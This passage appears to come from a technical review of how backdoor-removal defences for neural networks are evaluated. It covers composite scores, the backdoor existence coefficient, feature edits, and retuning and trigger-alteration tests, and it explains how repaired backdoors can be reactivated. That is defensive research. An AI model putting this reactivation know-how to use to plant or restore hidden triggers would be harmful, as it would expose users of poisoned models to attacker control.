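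To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues trained a "twin" of each backdoored network in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. They then applied the same defences to the twins. Three defences based on fine-tuning raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points with the original WaNet settings, but lowered it by 0.78 points with a proper training schedule. When the researchers trained the BadNets twins on the faulty schedule, a loss of 0.50 points became a gain of 2.08.

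This is another reason to run a defence on a clean model too. With the benchmark's ordinary BadNets settings, seven of eight defences reduced the clean twins' accuracy by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU), and the eighth, ABL, left the twins unusable.

### What composite scores hide

Scores that combine attack success and accuracy usually contain no information about individual classes. Hsieh and colleagues use

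$$\text{Score}=\left(1-\frac{\text{ASR after}}{\text{ASR before}}\right)\times\frac{\text{clean accuracy after}}{\text{clean accuracy of a retrained model}} .$$

The next table shows this score for their CIFAR-10 results, and the two composite scores described earlier, Fidelity (from Zhu, Tang and colleagues) and the defence effectiveness rate (DER, from *BackdoorBench*). All three are calculated from the published averages. "Activation fine-tuning" is a rival method that trains the network to have similar activations on clean and triggered images.

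| Network | ASR | Clean accuracy | Bird accuracy | Hsieh score | Fidelity | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 0.0% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 0.948 |
| Edited, then repaired | 9.8% | 59.9% | 42.1% | 76.4% | 71.0% | 0.871 |
| Activation fine-tuning | 5.3% | 69.6% | 58.1% | 93.6% | 91.3% | 0.942 |
| Retrained without poison | 4.0% | 70.3% | 60.6% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 0.951 |

The edited network recognises no birds, but all three of its scores are within three points of the retrained network's (or 0.003 on the DER scale). Fidelity and DER rank it above activation fine-tuning, which kept bird accuracy close to normal and had an ASR only about one point above the retrained network's. One reason is that these scores keep improving as ASR falls to zero, even below the natural target rate.

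Fidelity is clean accuracy minus ASR, so leaving the backdoor working on 10% of inputs lowers it as much as losing 10 points of accuracy, although a user might care far more about one than the other. With 100 equally common classes, a model that never predicts the target class but is otherwise unchanged still has a Fidelity of about 99%.

A useless model can get a higher DER than an unrepaired one. The CIFAR-100 network that Song and colleagues backdoored with BadNets had 66.4% clean accuracy and an ASR of 88.9%. If a repair made it give every image the same non-target label, accuracy would fall to 1% and ASR to 0%, for a DER of 0.62. Leaving the network unchanged gives a DER of 0.5. Xu and colleagues point out that a limit on ASR has the same weakness unless it is paired with a minimum accuracy, since destroying the model meets the limit.

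DER also ignores any rise in clean accuracy. The D3 repair that lowered accuracy on one class by about 25 points therefore scores 0.931, the same as if it had left every class untouched. Ignoring rises also hides the false gains from badly trained starting models, which are recorded as no loss. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that its method, TSBD, averaged 91.70% accuracy against 91.34% without a defence, and cites this as evidence that TSBD removes backdoors with the least harm. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on twins of the badly trained models, the twins also gained accuracy, by 38% as much as the backdoored models did.

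Some researchers use DER to choose a defence's settings as well as to compare defences. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) selects the operating point with the highest DER, which it describes as a balance between competing objectives. A defender who used that rule to choose between the edited CIFAR-10 network and its repaired version would pick the one that can't recognise birds.

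## Checking whether the backdoor remains in the model's internal features

A repair can preserve accuracy and lower the attack success rate (ASR) to the clean model's level while leaving in place most of what the network learned about the trigger. Because predicted labels alone don't reveal this, researchers also measure the output scores that determine the labels and the internal activations that determine the scores, though these measurements are harder to interpret than an ASR.

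### How the label can change while the features stay the same

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and the highest-scoring class becomes the label. Each score is a weighted sum of the network's features (the activations just before the last layer) plus a constant called the bias. Suppose a tester shows a backdoored network a photograph of a dog, with and without the coloured square, and a repair then lowers the bias for "airplane" by 2.1 and changes nothing else.

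| | Airplane | Dog | Cat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no trigger | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | Dog |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 8.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | Airplane |
| Repaired, no trigger | −0.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | Dog |
| Repaired, with trigger | 5.9 | 6.0 | 1.0 | Dog |

The square raises the airplane score by 6 points both before and after the repair, but 5.9 is just too low to beat the dog's 6.0. The attack now fails on this image even though every feature is exactly as it was. (A repair this crude would also make the network miss some real airplanes, so target-class accuracy might expose it. A more selective change to the last layer might not have that cost.)

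### Measuring scores instead of labels

Measuring how much the trigger raises the target class's probability gives more detail than checking the predicted label. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the repaired network above, the probability of "airplane" is 0.2% without the square and 47% with it. A tester can average this increase over images from other classes and subtract the same average for a clean reference model.

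When the target's score is far below the highest score, its probability hardly changes, so it is also useful to measure the margin, which is the target's score minus the highest other score. For example, if the trigger raises the margin from −12 to −6, it clearly still has an effect, but the target's probability stays below 0.3%. The raw target score is less suitable for comparing networks, because adding the same constant to all of a network's scores doesn't change its predictions.

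*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes a backdoor whose target could be identified from the model's scores but not from its labels. The researchers had put a backdoor with the target "banana" into CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When they added a reconstructed version of the trigger to images, the model labelled them "television". A clean CLIP model did the same, so that label was a natural effect of the pattern. But when the researchers compared the two models' scores on these images, the scores for "banana" had shifted most.

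Looking only at the target's score can miss a trigger that now pushes inputs towards a different wrong class. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how a common unlearning method can cause this. Gradient ascent changes the model so as to increase its loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, $z_k$ its score and $t$ the target, the loss is $-\log p_t$ and its slopes are

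$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq t).$$

Moving up these slopes lowers the target class's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability. The same rule applies to the true class, so if "cat" is the second most probable class after the target for a dog image with the trigger, the "cat" score rises more than the "dog" score.

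To detect any such change, a tester can compare the whole set of probabilities without the trigger, $p$, to the set with it, $q$. One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any class's probability between the two sets to at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 therefore means that the trigger changed no class's probability by more than 10 percentage points. Chapagain and colleagues train their model to minimise a two-way version of this divergence, along with the difference between its hidden activations on clean and triggered text. After such training, a low divergence for the same triggers is weak evidence of removal. They also caution that their argument gives no guarantee for every possible trigger. As with ASR, the right comparison is a clean model's divergence, which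 may not be zero.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) proposed the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) to measure how much of a backdoor remains inside a repaired network. Computing it requires the repaired network $D$, the original backdoored network $A$, a clean network $C$ and a set of triggered images.

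The tester first runs the backdoored network on images with and without the trigger and, in each layer, picks the neurons whose activations change most. The tester then takes the neurons in the same positions in the repaired and clean networks.

Next, the tester compares the networks' activations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed in 2019. In one layer of one network, the chosen neurons give each triggered image a list of activations. The tester subtracts each neuron's average over all the images. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, the tester then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a number $K_{ij}$ that is large when the network represents the two images similarly. A second network gives its own table of numbers, $L_{ij}$. In its common linear form, CKA measures how well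 the two tables match:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. It will be high if both networks represent two triggered dogs as similar to each other and different from a triggered truck, even if they use different neurons to do so.

Finally, the tester rescales the similarities so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. Let $S_{DA}$ be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks in a given layer, and $S_{CA}$ the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones. Any network's similarity to itself is 1, so with $N$ layers

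$$\text{BEC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{layers}}\frac{S_{DA}-S_{CA}}{1-S_{CA}} .$$

For example, if $S_{CA}$ is 0.4 in some layer and $S_{DA}$ is 0.85, the layer contributes $0.45/0.6$, or 0.75.

### Repairs with low attack success and high BEC

Zhu, Liang and Wu measured BEC after applying six defences to CIFAR-10 networks with seven different backdoors. Two of the defences, SAU (a form of adversarial unlearning) and FST, had similarly low average ASRs of 2.1% and 2.4%. But BEC was relatively low after SAU and notably high after FST. A likely reason is that FST resets and retrains the network's final layer. Like the bias change in the dog example, this can disconnect the backdoor's features from the label without removing them.

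They also tested whether BEC predicts how easily an attacker can reactivate a backdoor by slightly altering the trigger. For most of the attacks, the correlation across defences was strong, but this is limited evidence because with only six defences a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. One of the six, Neural Cleanse, had also left four of the seven backdoors at full strength. If the correlations include those networks, they may partly reflect the fact that an intact backdoor has a high BEC and still works. A low BEC offered little protection, since reactivation succeeded on 91% of images even after SAU.

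Zhu, Wei and colleagues published a newer set of BEC results in their paper on complete backdoor unlearning. Their numbers need converting before anyone compares them with the original scale. They found that BEC can fall below zero, so they passed it through a curve that keeps every score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{published score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(\text{BEC}-0.5)}} .$$

On this scale, a clean network scores 0.12 and the backdoored network scores 0.88. The measurement covers only the last ten convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, because earlier layers respond to more general features and are more sensitive to noise.

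Converted back to the original scale, their results include more repairs with low ASR but high BEC. Against BadNets, the pruning method EP reduced ASR to 0.9% but left a BEC of 0.73, and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) reduced it to 0.2% but left a BEC of 0.62. Their own method, BI-BAU, had the lowest average published score, 0.108, just below SAU's 0.115. Both averages are slightly below a clean network's score.

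Judged by BEC alone, SAU and BI-BAU both removed the backdoors. But the two methods differed sharply in a retuning test, which briefly retrains the model on a few triggered examples. The table gives the results for WaNet. BTI-DBF is a defence that reconstructs the trigger and then unlearns it.

| Defence | ASR after repair | Published score | BEC on the original scale | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
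| ANP | 0.6% | 0.585 | 0.59 | 6.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 8.0% | 0.219 | 0.18 | 97.7% |
| SAU | 1.8% | 0.177 | 0.11 | 96.1% |
| BI-BAU | 1.3% | 0.176 | 0.11 | 12.8% |

SAU and BI-BAU have nearly the same BEC, but the backdoor returned after only one of them. ANP has by far the highest BEC and the lowest ASR after retuning. The correlation between BEC and ASR after retuning is −0.02 across the 28 combinations of attack and defence for which the paper gives both figures. The correlation between BEC and ASR after an attack that alters the inputs instead of retuning the model is 0.18. Both correlations are too small to distinguish from zero.

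Some of this mismatch may arise because the paper's experiments used different networks. BTI-DBF's ASR against the Blended attack is 5.6% in one of the paper's tables and 82.6% in another, so the networks with BEC scores may not be the ones that were retuned. The two research groups also report different results for I-BAU, the adversarial unlearning method of Zeng and colleagues. Its BEC was relatively low in the 2024 experiments but between 0.37 and 0.69 for six of the seven attacks in the 2026 ones. Until someone resolves these differences, a low BEC is a poor reason to skip a retuning test.

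### Weaknesses of BEC

BEC requires the trigger, the original backdoored network and a clean network. A defender who has downloaded a suspicious model usually has only the backdoored network.

Because BEC is an average across layers, it can hide a layer where the backdoor is intact. If nine layers score 0 and the tenth scores 1, BEC is 0.1, which looks close to clean. Testers should therefore report each layer's score, especially those of the last few layers, whose activations most directly determine the label.

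The zero point is also unreliable. A repaired network starts as a copy of the backdoored one, so a neuron in a given position usually still does a similar job. In a clean network trained separately, that neuron may do something unrelated. The repaired network could therefore resemble the backdoored one more than the clean network does, even if the backdoor is gone. To estimate the size of this effect, a tester could fine-tune a clean network in the same way as the repaired one and measure how similar it remains to its original version.

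BEC can also fall below zero. BI-BAU's score against the Input-Aware attack, for example, converts to a BEC of about −0.56. Zero already represents no backdoor, so a negative value means only that the repaired network resembles the backdoored one less than the clean network does. Heavy retraining or damage could cause this. Calculating BEC for several more clean networks would show how far from zero a network without the backdoor can be.

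CKA also subtracts each neuron's average activation, which can hide a successful repair. Suppose a trigger adds the same fixed amounts to the chosen neurons' activations on every image, and a repair removes exactly those amounts. Subtracting the averages makes the activations before and after the repair identical, so CKA and BEC are both 1, even though the trigger no longer affects these neurons. Real triggers don't shift every image equally, so it is unclear how much this distorts published scores.

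A simpler test measures how far the trigger moves an image's features within the repaired network and within a clean one, then compares the two distances. This avoids comparing neurons in different networks. Yu measured the movement in backdoored ResNet-18 networks, but didn't make the comparison. In the final block of layers, the cosine distance between an image's features with and without the trigger (0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles) was between 0.55 and 0.70 for four attacks. The test still requires the trigger, and a large movement isn't necessarily towards the target class.

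### Removing the trigger's direction

Even when a tester can identify the trigger's effect on the features, removing that effect may not stop the attack. Yu tested this on CIFAR-10 under more favourable conditions than most defenders would have, using 5,000 pairs of images for each network, with the trigger in only one image of each pair. For each pair, Yu subtracted the clean image's features from the triggered image's, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these differences were largest.

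If $h$ is an image's list of features and $u$ is a direction of length 1, then $h\cdot u$ is the amount of $h$ that lies along $u$. The edit removes that amount:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u .$$

Yu tried removing between 1 and 256 directions, completely or partly, and chose the setting with the lowest sum of ASR and lost accuracy. Completely removing only the strongest direction worked best for every attack. In the table below, the SIG attack adds a faint wave pattern to the image. The margin is the target's score minus the highest other score, averaged over triggered images.

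| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Similarity of $u$ to the target's weights | Average margin after the edit | Share of predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.3% | 13.9% | 0.960 | −0.67 | 85.8% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 68.3% | 0.967 | 0.11 | 32.5% |
| Blended | 100% | 88.8% | 0.961 | 0.44 | 11.8% |
| SIG | 100% | 94.1% | 0.928 | 0.75 | 6.0% |

The edit worked fairly well only against BadNets. In all four cases, $u$ pointed in nearly the same direction as the last layer's weights for the target class, so the edit's failures in the other cases weren't caused by missing that class.

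### When a prediction changes

Whether the edit changes a label depends on the size of its effect on the scores. For a triggered image that the network puts in the target class, let $m$ be the target's lead over the best other class before the edit:

$$m=s_t-s_o .$$

Suppose the edit lowers the target's score by $\delta_t$ and raises the best other score by $\delta_o$. The new lead is

$$(s_t-\delta_t)-(s_o+\delta_o)=m-(\delta_t+\delta_o) .$$

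The prediction leaves the target class when this is negative, that is, when

$$m<\delta_t+\delta_o .$$

In the dog example, the backdoored network's target lead was $8-6=2$. If an edit lowers the airplane score by 1.2 and raises the dog score by 0.3, the lead falls to 0.5, but the network still labels the image "airplane".

The fall in the target's score is easy to calculate from the edit. If the last layer's weights for the target are $w_t$, removing $(h\cdot u)\,u$ from the features lowers the score by

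$$\delta_t=(h\cdot u)(u\cdot w_t) .$$

Similarity between $u$ and $w_t$ affects only the second factor. It doesn't determine the size of the original lead or how the other classes' scores change. Even at a similarity of 0.96, the part of $w_t$ at right angles to $u$ is 28% as long as $w_t$, so features along that part can still favour the target.

Across four attacks with three training runs each, the target class's average lead after the edit had a correlation of −0.982 with the share of predictions that changed. A strong correlation is expected, because a prediction leaves the target class when its lead becomes negative. Measuring the lead still helps explain failed edits, because it shows whether the original lead was too large or the edit barely changed the scores. Another possible explanation is that triggers are harder to remove when their effect is spread over more directions. This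 spread had a correlation of 0.976 with the difficulty of removal in a single training run per attack, but only 0.275 with all three runs.

Yu also tried LEACE, which edits the features so that no linear probe can distinguish triggered from clean inputs in the data used to fit it. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the features. Average ASR barely changed, from 99.5% to 99.2%, so a linear probe would have missed a backdoor that still worked almost every time.

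This is possible because LEACE replaces the information it removes with an average over the clean and triggered features used for fitting, and that average can still favour the target class. Consistent with this, accuracy on genuine members of the target class rose from 96.9% to 99.6%.

### InstantForget compared with a clean model

Yu's own method, InstantForget, measures how far an input's features are from the clean average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. If the distance is above a threshold, it replaces all the features with the average for clean images outside the target class, instead of removing a direction from them.

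ASR depended on what replaced the flagged features. The threshold flagged 92.6% of triggered images on average, but replacing their features with zeros left ASR at 99.8%. When every feature is zero, the class scores equal the biases, so "airplane" must have had the highest bias in nearly all these networks. The flagged images were still labelled "airplane" even though their features no longer contained any information about the trigger. Replacing the features with the average for all clean images gave an ASR of 83.1%, while using the average for non-target images gave 7.1%.

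Yu counted only images from outside the target class. By the same count, networks retrained on clean data averaged 2.0%.

| Attack | ASR with InstantForget | ASR of retrained networks | Excess ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0 |
| Blended | 0.0% | 0.1% | −0.1 |
| SIG | 0.0% | 0.2% | −0.2 |
| WaNet | 27.7% | 7.0% | 20.7 |
| Average | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.1 |

The entire excess comes from WaNet, where about 22% of the backdoor's original activity remained after subtracting the baseline. Results for WaNet also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. For the other three attacks, ASR was as low as in a clean network, but the repaired networks were less accurate than the retrained ones. Accuracy was 89.2% against 95.3% on ordinary images, and 84.7% against 96.4% on the target class.

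InstantForget changes none of the network's weights, so BEC calculated from the layers before the edit would be exactly 1, even for the attacks where ASR had fallen to the clean level. This matters if someone can copy the weights without the edit, because the copy has a working backdoor. Someone who can only send the network images still has to get past the edit.

### The dispute over what leftover features prove

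Zhu, Liang and Wu interpret a high BEC as evidence that the backdoor is dormant rather than gone. Abad, Franch and colleagues similarly hold that blocking one trigger leaves others usable. In one experiment, they generated alternative triggers for a backdoored network and fine-tuned it on images with those triggers and the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, ASR remained above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blend on both network designs. For Input-Aware, ASR fell to near-random levels on CIFAR-10 but stayed high on CIFAR-100.

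That experiment shows that this kind of fine-tuning is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about what remains after a successful repair. Even the triggers used in the fine-tuning often kept working, so the training may have been too weak to remove them. A better test of the theory would start with repairs that had clearly eliminated one trigger, then check whether other triggers still worked through the same features.

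The main argument against treating leftover features as a surviving backdoor is that a network can compute a feature without using it. The construction by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, described earlier, is the extreme case of this. The same BEC could therefore be harmless in a network that outsiders can only query, but a serious warning in one that someone will later fine-tune.

Interventions provide better evidence than similarity scores about whether a repaired network's features can still produce the backdoor behavior. For example, a tester could attach the backdoored network's original final layer to the repaired network's features. If the combined network classifies dog images with the trigger as "airplane" and ordinary dog images as "dog", the backdoor features have survived in a form the original layer can use. This means the repair mainly disconnected the backdoor, though it doesn't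 establish how easily an attacker could reconnect it. If the trigger has no effect, the backdoor may still be present, because the repair could have rearranged the features enough that the original layer can no longer use them.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for language models that defenders can use without knowing the trigger. It compares a suspicious model's weights with those of a trusted reference, and uses a group of clean fine-tuned models to judge which differences are unusual. Without running the model, it can often rank part of the trigger phrase first among tens of thousands of word pieces. But the paper also shows that an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor, so a model isn't proven clean when the method finds no trigger. If it does find one, further tests are needed to establish whether the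 trigger still affects the model's outputs.

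## Checking whether the backdoor can be brought back

Leftover backdoor features matter most if someone can reactivate them. Researchers test for this by training the repaired model a little more, or by slightly changing the trigger without changing the model's weights. Either way, they need a clean model for comparison, because a model that never had the backdoor can also learn one or be fooled by small changes to an image. Some attackers build backdoors that stay inactive until later training or a data deletion activates them, so the result can depend on when the tester measures.

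### The retuning test

The retuning test briefly trains the repaired model on data that includes a few triggered examples with the attacker's label, then measures the attack success rate (ASR) again. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster than a clean reference model given the same training, the repair left something behind that makes the backdoor easier to learn.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min and colleagues retuned CIFAR-10 networks with five passes through 1,000 training images. Between one and ten of these images had the trigger, depending on the attack. The rest were ordinary images with correct labels, which kept the networks accurate.

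The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks with 5% of the training data poisoned, averaged over four attacks. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network toward weights that still perform well when changed slightly. The "true trigger" row is a best case, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with correct labels.

| Network | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
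|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Unlearned with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Before retuning, the network repaired with FST had an ASR indistinguishable from a clean network's, but afterwards its backdoor worked on 94% of images. Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST across their main experiments, though these had been two of the best-performing defences. Few defenders know the true trigger, but the row for the repair that used it is still useful because it shows that a network can lose a backdoor and then not easily relearn it.

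The backdoor didn't return every time. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data with the Blended attack, ASR after ANP and retuning was 0.8%, below the clean network's 2.8%. After I-BAU, the BadNets backdoor returned at full strength in a ResNet-18, but in the larger ResNet-50 its ASR reached only 17.9%, compared with 4.1% for the clean network. A retuning result for one attack and one network design doesn't reliably predict the result for others.

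### Why the comparison is about speed

Any model can learn a backdoor from enough examples, so a high ASR after retuning doesn't show that the backdoor survived unlearning unless a clean model would have scored much lower after the same retuning. Min and colleagues used only five BadNets examples among the 1,000 images because ten would have raised a clean network's ASR significantly.

Let $R_u(m,s)$ be the repaired model's ASR after $s$ training steps on data with $m$ triggered examples, and $R_c(m,s)$ the clean model's. The quantity of interest is

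$$R_u(m,s)-R_c(m,s),$$

which is excess ASR again, with a baseline that rises as training goes on. The difference is small when $m$ and $s$ are tiny, because neither model has learned anything yet. It is small again when they are large, because both models have learned the backdoor. In between, it can be anything up to nearly 100 points. These numbers are invented, but they show the shape:

| Triggered examples | Clean model | Repaired model | Difference (points) |
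|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 15% | 14.3 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 48% | 47.1 |
| 5 | 2% | 91% | 89 |
| 10 | 12% | 98% | 86 |
| 20 | 55% | 99% | 44 |
| 50 | 93% | 100% | 7 |

Here the repaired model reaches 50% ASR after about two triggered examples and the clean model after about 19, so the old backdoor cuts the number of examples needed by roughly nine tenths. Measuring the whole curve is much more informative than measuring one point, because a tester who measured ASR only after one example, or only after 50, would see a modest gap and might conclude that little of the backdoor was left.

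### Choosing the number of examples and steps

A tester can use the clean model to set the range, starting with so few triggered examples that the clean model stays at its natural target rate, then adding more until it learns the backdoor. Reaching that upper end confirms that the training is strong enough to teach a backdoor. If even the clean model never learns it, a low score for the repaired model could mean that the learning rate was too low.

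Numbers from one experiment don't carry over to another. On CIFAR-100, Min and colleagues used 25 triggered examples for BadNets instead of five, and the clean network's ASR after retuning was still only 0.25%. They had started those networks from weights trained on ImageNet and retuned them with a learning rate one tenth as high.

The number of retuning steps it takes for the backdoor to return also matters. Five epochs on 1,000 images come to about 40 weight updates with batches of 128. A backdoor that returns on the second update is much more worrying than one that returns on the thirtieth, but a single measurement at the end can't distinguish them. Measuring ASR every few updates takes little extra compute, and so does recording clean accuracy at the same points, in case the retuning itself damages the model.

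With so few triggered examples, the result also depends on which ones the tester picks. For the Blended attack, Min and colleagues used a single triggered image. They report that retuning took a clean ResNet-18 from 0.9% to 8.1% in one set of results and from 0.9% to 2.8% in another. The two sets differ in how heavily the attacker had poisoned the backdoored networks, which can't affect a clean one, so the gap probably reflects chance variation between runs or an unstated change in the procedure. An excess of five points in such a test would therefore mean little. Repeating the test with different triggered images on several clean models would show how large an excess has to be to be meaningful.

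Two further controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is to fine-tune the repaired model on ordinary images only. If the backdoor returns, the triggered examples weren't needed to restore it, and anyone who fine-tunes the model could bring it back by accident. The other is to teach the repaired model a new trigger. If it learns the new trigger as quickly as the old one, it may learn any backdoor quickly, in which case relearning the old one quickly isn't evidence that the old one survived.

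The new trigger would also help interpret results from models that relearn more slowly than a clean one. After retuning for the Blended attack, the network unlearned with the true trigger scored 4.9%, compared with 8.1% for the clean network. A lower score is unsurprising because the defender had trained the unlearned network, but not the clean one, to ignore exactly that pattern. A model can therefore pass the test for a known trigger because it resists that trigger specifically.

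### Distance from the backdoored weights

Why does the true trigger produce a lasting repair when other methods don't? Min and colleagues explain it by where each repair leaves the weights. The weights of a network are a long list of numbers, so it is possible to blend two networks of the same design by taking a weighted average of each entry. If $W_0$ is the backdoored network and $W_1$ the repaired one, the blends between them are

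$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1 .$$

The blend is the repaired network at $t=1$ and the backdoored one at $t=0$. The researchers measured ASR at points between the two. For ordinary repairs, ASR had risen above 20% by the time the blend was somewhat more than half backdoored. For the network unlearned with the true trigger, ASR was still 2% or less at that point, and the backdoor reappeared only when the blend was more than 80% backdoored.

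On this account, most methods stop as soon as ASR is low, at a point from which the backdoored model is still easy to reach. A few training steps are then enough to slide back. ("Close" here means that ASR returns early along the line. It doesn't mean that the weights have moved only a short way, since the lines for different repairs can have different lengths.)

The measurements alone don't prove this, because retuning needn't follow a straight line. But the researchers also built a repair method on the idea, path-aware minimisation (PAM), and its results are better evidence. At each training step, PAM starts from the current weights $W$ and moves a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model:

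$$\tilde W=W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert}.$$

The method computes a weight update at $\tilde W$ that trains the model to classify images correctly, including images with a reconstructed trigger, and applies that update to $W$. Because the backdoor is stronger at $\tilde W$ than at $W$, the updates continue to counter it even after ASR at $W$ has fallen.

A larger $\rho$ made the backdoor harder to restore, as it should if the account is right. This table shows results for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. In the same set of experiments, the clean network scored 8.1% after retuning.

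| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Combining reconstructed triggers with careful fine-tuning is not enough to produce the benefit. With BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers and FT-SAM's training, ASR after retuning was still 92–100%.

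Averaged over the four attacks, the PAM networks scored 4.5% after retuning, close to the clean networks' 2.7%. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the averages were 7.5% and 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do this, although they found that performance changed little once $\rho$ was above 0.3.

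### A harder test in 2026

In June 2026, Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the retuning test with ten attacks, including several that mix the backdoor's features with those the network uses for ordinary images. They also tested their own method, BI-BAU. Unlike other adversarial unlearning methods, it searches for input changes that make the original backdoored network choose the target class while leaving the image's real content recognisable. Only one of its two versions needs to know the target class.

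The table gives averages over the attacks (nine of them for the GTSRB road signs).

| Repair | CIFAR-10, before retuning | CIFAR-10, after | Tiny ImageNet, after | GTSRB, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 3.9% | 12.5% | 31.9% | 4.7% |
| BI-BAU, target known | 4.0% | 16.7% | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 64.6% | 31.9% |
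| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 45.6% |

BI-BAU did far better on average than the other practical methods, but it failed against some attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, with the version that doesn't know the target, the SIG backdoor returned to an ASR of 96.7% and the clean-label Narcissus backdoor to 66.7%. Some of the other methods' averages also include backdoors that the repair had never removed, so retuning didn't cause all of the ASR in the "after" columns.

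BI-BAU's success fits the explanation based on distance. One term in its training objective rewards moving away from the backdoored weights, especially those that matter for the altered images. On four of the attacks, ASR after retuning was 5.5% with the full method and 74.6% without both that term and another that aligns the altered images with the backdoor. Because the researchers removed the two terms together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

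The method also lowered accuracy, from 90.3% to 84.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.8% to 36.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Against two attacks that the researchers had strengthened to defeat BI-BAU, ASR after retuning averaged 7.7%, but accuracy fell by about 18 points. Such a large drop makes the low ASR harder to interpret, because a network that has lost useful features may be slow to learn anything, including a backdoor. Retuning the network with a new trigger would help to show whether unlearning removed the original backdoor or just made the network slower to learn.

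These result tables have no row for a clean network, which makes at least one result hard to interpret. Refool, an attack whose trigger imitates a reflection, returned to 70.8% after unlearning with the true trigger. Even that unlearning may have left much of the backdoor behind, or a clean network might also learn Refool from the two triggered images in the test. We can't tell which from the 11.6% for BI-BAU, because a network trained to withstand many input changes may learn new triggers more slowly than a clean one.

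PAM's results also differ widely from the original ones. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 10% of the data poisoned, Min and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.5% after retuning, while Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured 58.1%. Both teams used five triggered images, but one possible reason for the gap is the number of ordinary images mixed in with them. Min and colleagues used nearly 1,000, whereas Zhu, Wei and colleagues report using 0.02% of the training set, which is ten. If that figure is right, a third of their retuning images had the trigger, instead of one in 200, which made their test much harsher. The figure could also be a slip for 2%, which would match the original test. Running a clean network through the same procedure would have shown how harsh the test was.

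### Altering the trigger and leaving the weights alone

An attacker who can only send images to a model can't retune it, but may still be able to change the trigger. A repair that blocks the original trigger might not block a close variant. To test for this, evaluators keep the repaired model fixed, search for a small change to the trigger that raises ASR, and then measure ASR on new images with the changed trigger.

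Zhu, Liang and Wu ran this test on CIFAR-10 networks with seven backdoors. They looked for one change that worked on all images and moved no pixel value by more than 5% of its range. They ran one version of the search with access to the network's weights, and another in which they could only send images and read the output scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Network | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights visible | Altered trigger, queries only |
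|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| Repaired with SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| Repaired with FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Clean | Not reported | 85.0% | 57.0% |

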